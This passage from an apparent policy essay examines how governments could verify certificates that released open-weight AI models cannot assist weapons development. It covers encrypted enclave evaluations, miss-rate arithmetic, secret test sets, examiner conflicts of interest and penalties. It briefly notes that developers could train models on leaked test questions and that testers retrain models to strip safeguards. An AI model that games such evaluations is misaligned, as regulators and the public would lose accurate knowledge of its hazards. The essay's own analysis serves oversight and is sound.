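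They could also use the method from *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which the paper tried on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's closed models. The developer loads the model and the examiner loads the questions into a protected area of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory. Before sending anything, both sides check a signed record of the software running there. Only the overall results come out. In one trial, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions, so a government body examined a foreign company's model without either side revealing its secrets.

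*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a similar system that would publish signed results tied to specific weights. A government could attach such a result to a certificate before release, and anyone who later downloaded the model could confirm that its weights were the ones audited.

The protection fails if the cloud company and the chipmaker work together to break it. In the Google trial, the model's owner also ran the cloud, so the examiners had to trust that Google would not collude with the hardware manufacturers. Beijing is unlikely to trust American chips that much, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing hardware could withstand a determined state. A weapons test also requires both questioning the model and retraining it, and retraining is the harder of the two to do inside such a system.

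### How many dangerous models would get through

Suppose that over several years, a country's developers build 20 models that really are hazardous, and that testers miss 5% of hazardous models. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so missing one model makes it no more likely that testers miss another. The chance of catching all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

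1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

A no-assistance certificate for those years would probably be false, even though the testers caught 19 out of 20 hazardous models on average. A tested-release certificate would be true, because every published model had passed the tests.

A second team testing the models before release could greatly reduce the risk of a dangerous release. If it also missed 5% of hazardous models, and its misses were unrelated to the first team's, only 0.25% would get past both. The chance that both teams would miss at least one of the 20 models would fall to about 5%. If the second team instead tested the models only after publication, it would find most of the mistakes, but the chance of a dangerous release would remain 64%.

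The assumption of independence is optimistic. If both teams tested only the version of each model that refuses dangerous requests, they would probably miss the same models, and the second team would add very little. Teams from different countries, with their own questions and methods, are less likely to miss the same models.

The 5% figure is only an illustration. To measure the real rate, researchers would need a set of models already known to be hazardous, and no such set appears to exist.

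### Secret tests

Governments have good reasons to keep tests for weapons assistance secret. The questions and answers could help someone make a weapon, and developers who had seen the questions could train a model to do well on them. Test material also often gets into training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite researchers who found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models they examined.

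Nobody else can repeat a government's secret test. If the US government told other governments that a model had passed a classified test, they would have to take its word for the questions, the pass mark and the score.

A government could keep the test questions secret but publish a description of the test, the pass mark and the scores of human experts. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file before testing began, so that it couldn't quietly replace difficult questions later. A few trusted foreign examiners could then see the file and confirm that it matched the description.

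Each country could also write its own secret test and run it on everyone's open models. The examiners would have the weights, so the questions would never leave their computers. A developer can't train a model to pass a test it has never seen, and a government that signs a certificate would not know which questions its rivals would ask.

### When the promoter is also the examiner

In all three countries, the people who test models have institutional ties to people who want those models to succeed. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Chinese regulators answer to the same leadership that encourages open source. In France, the economy ministry's business directorate helps steer the national AI evaluation institute, and the state investment bank owns part of Mistral.

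An examiner in this position can produce a favourable result without lying, by choosing an easier test, spending one week instead of six trying to remove the safeguards, or describing a worrying result as inconclusive. Each choice can look reasonable on its own, and outsiders who see only the final score won't know about it.

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety until Congress split these jobs between two agencies in the 1970s. A similar argument has begun about AI. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, quotes Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who wants oversight of frontier models to sit in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Moving the work out of the intelligence agencies would make it more visible, but the conflict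 would remain if the civilian agency also had to help American companies win customers.

Examiners could declare their interests. Delegates to the biological weapons talks discussed such declarations for scientific advisers and worried that they would be ineffective without penalties. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, disagrees. In his experience, experts take declarations seriously because they could lose their reputation and future work over a false one. That is probably right about individual scientists, but it is less reassuring about an agency whose budget depends on a minister who has just praised the model.

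Rival governments have the opposite bias. American officials testing Kimi would be pleased to find a fault, as would Chinese officials testing Ergo. Other states can therefore put a lot of trust in a rival's confirmation that a model passed. If the rival reports a failure, a third country can download the same weights and check who is right.

### How much a certificate should change anyone's mind

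Suppose 50 of 100 governments keep their commitments, and all 50 sign a certificate. A share *q* of the 50 that don't comply also sign one.

If *q* is 1, all 100 governments sign, and only 50 of the certificates are true. Seeing a certificate leaves the chance that a government complies at 50%, exactly where it started. If *q* is 0.2, only 10 of the non-compliant governments sign. There are then 60 certificates, of which 50 are true, so the chance of compliance rises to 83%. In general, it is

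1 / (1 + *q*).

The result also depends on the initial level of trust. If another state thinks only 20 of the 100 governments comply, a certificate with *q* at 0.2 raises its belief that a certified government complies from 20% to 56%. Washington and Beijing may well start near 20%.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that compliant governments always sign. It fails for a no-assistance certificate, because careful governments know they can't support such a broad promise and most would refuse. If only 5 of the 50 compliant governments signed, along with 10 of the others, a signed certificate would lower the estimated chance that a government complies from 50% to 33%, so other states should be suspicious of a government willing to promise too much.

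At present *q* is probably close to 1, because a government would lose very little by issuing a false certificate about AI models. A dishonest government will sign when it expects to gain more than it loses. If it would gain 10 units from a certificate and lose 40 if exposed, it should sign only when the chance of exposure is below 25%. Other states can therefore lower *q* by making exposure more likely or more damaging.

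Shared tests make exposure of a false certificate more likely. If the three governments agreed on a test and a pass mark, each could run the test on the others' releases, and a false score would become known within weeks. This would work well for a tested-release certificate but less well for a reasonable-measures certificate, because a test can't show what officials knew or what they asked a company to do.

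Foreign examiners would help more if they had the weights before publication. American and British testers examined Kimi K3 before its release, but without the weights they couldn't retrain the model to see what it would do without its safeguards. If Moonshot had given them a copy, they could have checked this, the most important question, while the company could still cancel the release.

A government could also publish its refusals. A record of only approvals may mean that every model was safe or that the limit was never applied. Announcing that it had stopped a national champion from publishing a valuable model would be better evidence of enforcement, because a government that was only pretending to enforce the limit would be reluctant to give up such a release. None of the three governments appears to have announced such a refusal over weapons.

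A dishonest government could still stage a refusal by blocking a model that nobody wanted, and outsiders couldn't download the withheld model to test it themselves. A system like the one Google and Singapore tried would be most useful here, because foreign examiners could confirm that the blocked model was capable and had failed. Announcing the refusal would also reveal to thieves which company has dangerous weights, so the government might have to delay the announcement until the company had secured or deleted them.

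Penalties are the hardest of these measures to arrange. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an international body that could audit disputed cases and suspend a country's certification, which would limit its connections to approved computing infrastructure. Those limits would hurt a company that trains or hosts models, but not someone who runs a downloaded copy at home. Existing treaties suggest penalties for governments come slowly. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021, more than seven years after it joined.

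Finke expects that without stronger enforcement, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters more to a government that has to sign again every year, and more to France, which wants other Europeans to build on Mistral, than to a government whose models people will download anyway.

Any penalty should apply to false statements, not honest mistakes. If testers miss 5% of hazardous models, even a careful government will probably let one through eventually. If the penalty for admitting the mistake were as severe as for hiding it, the government would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the companies and hospitals that needed a warning would not get one.
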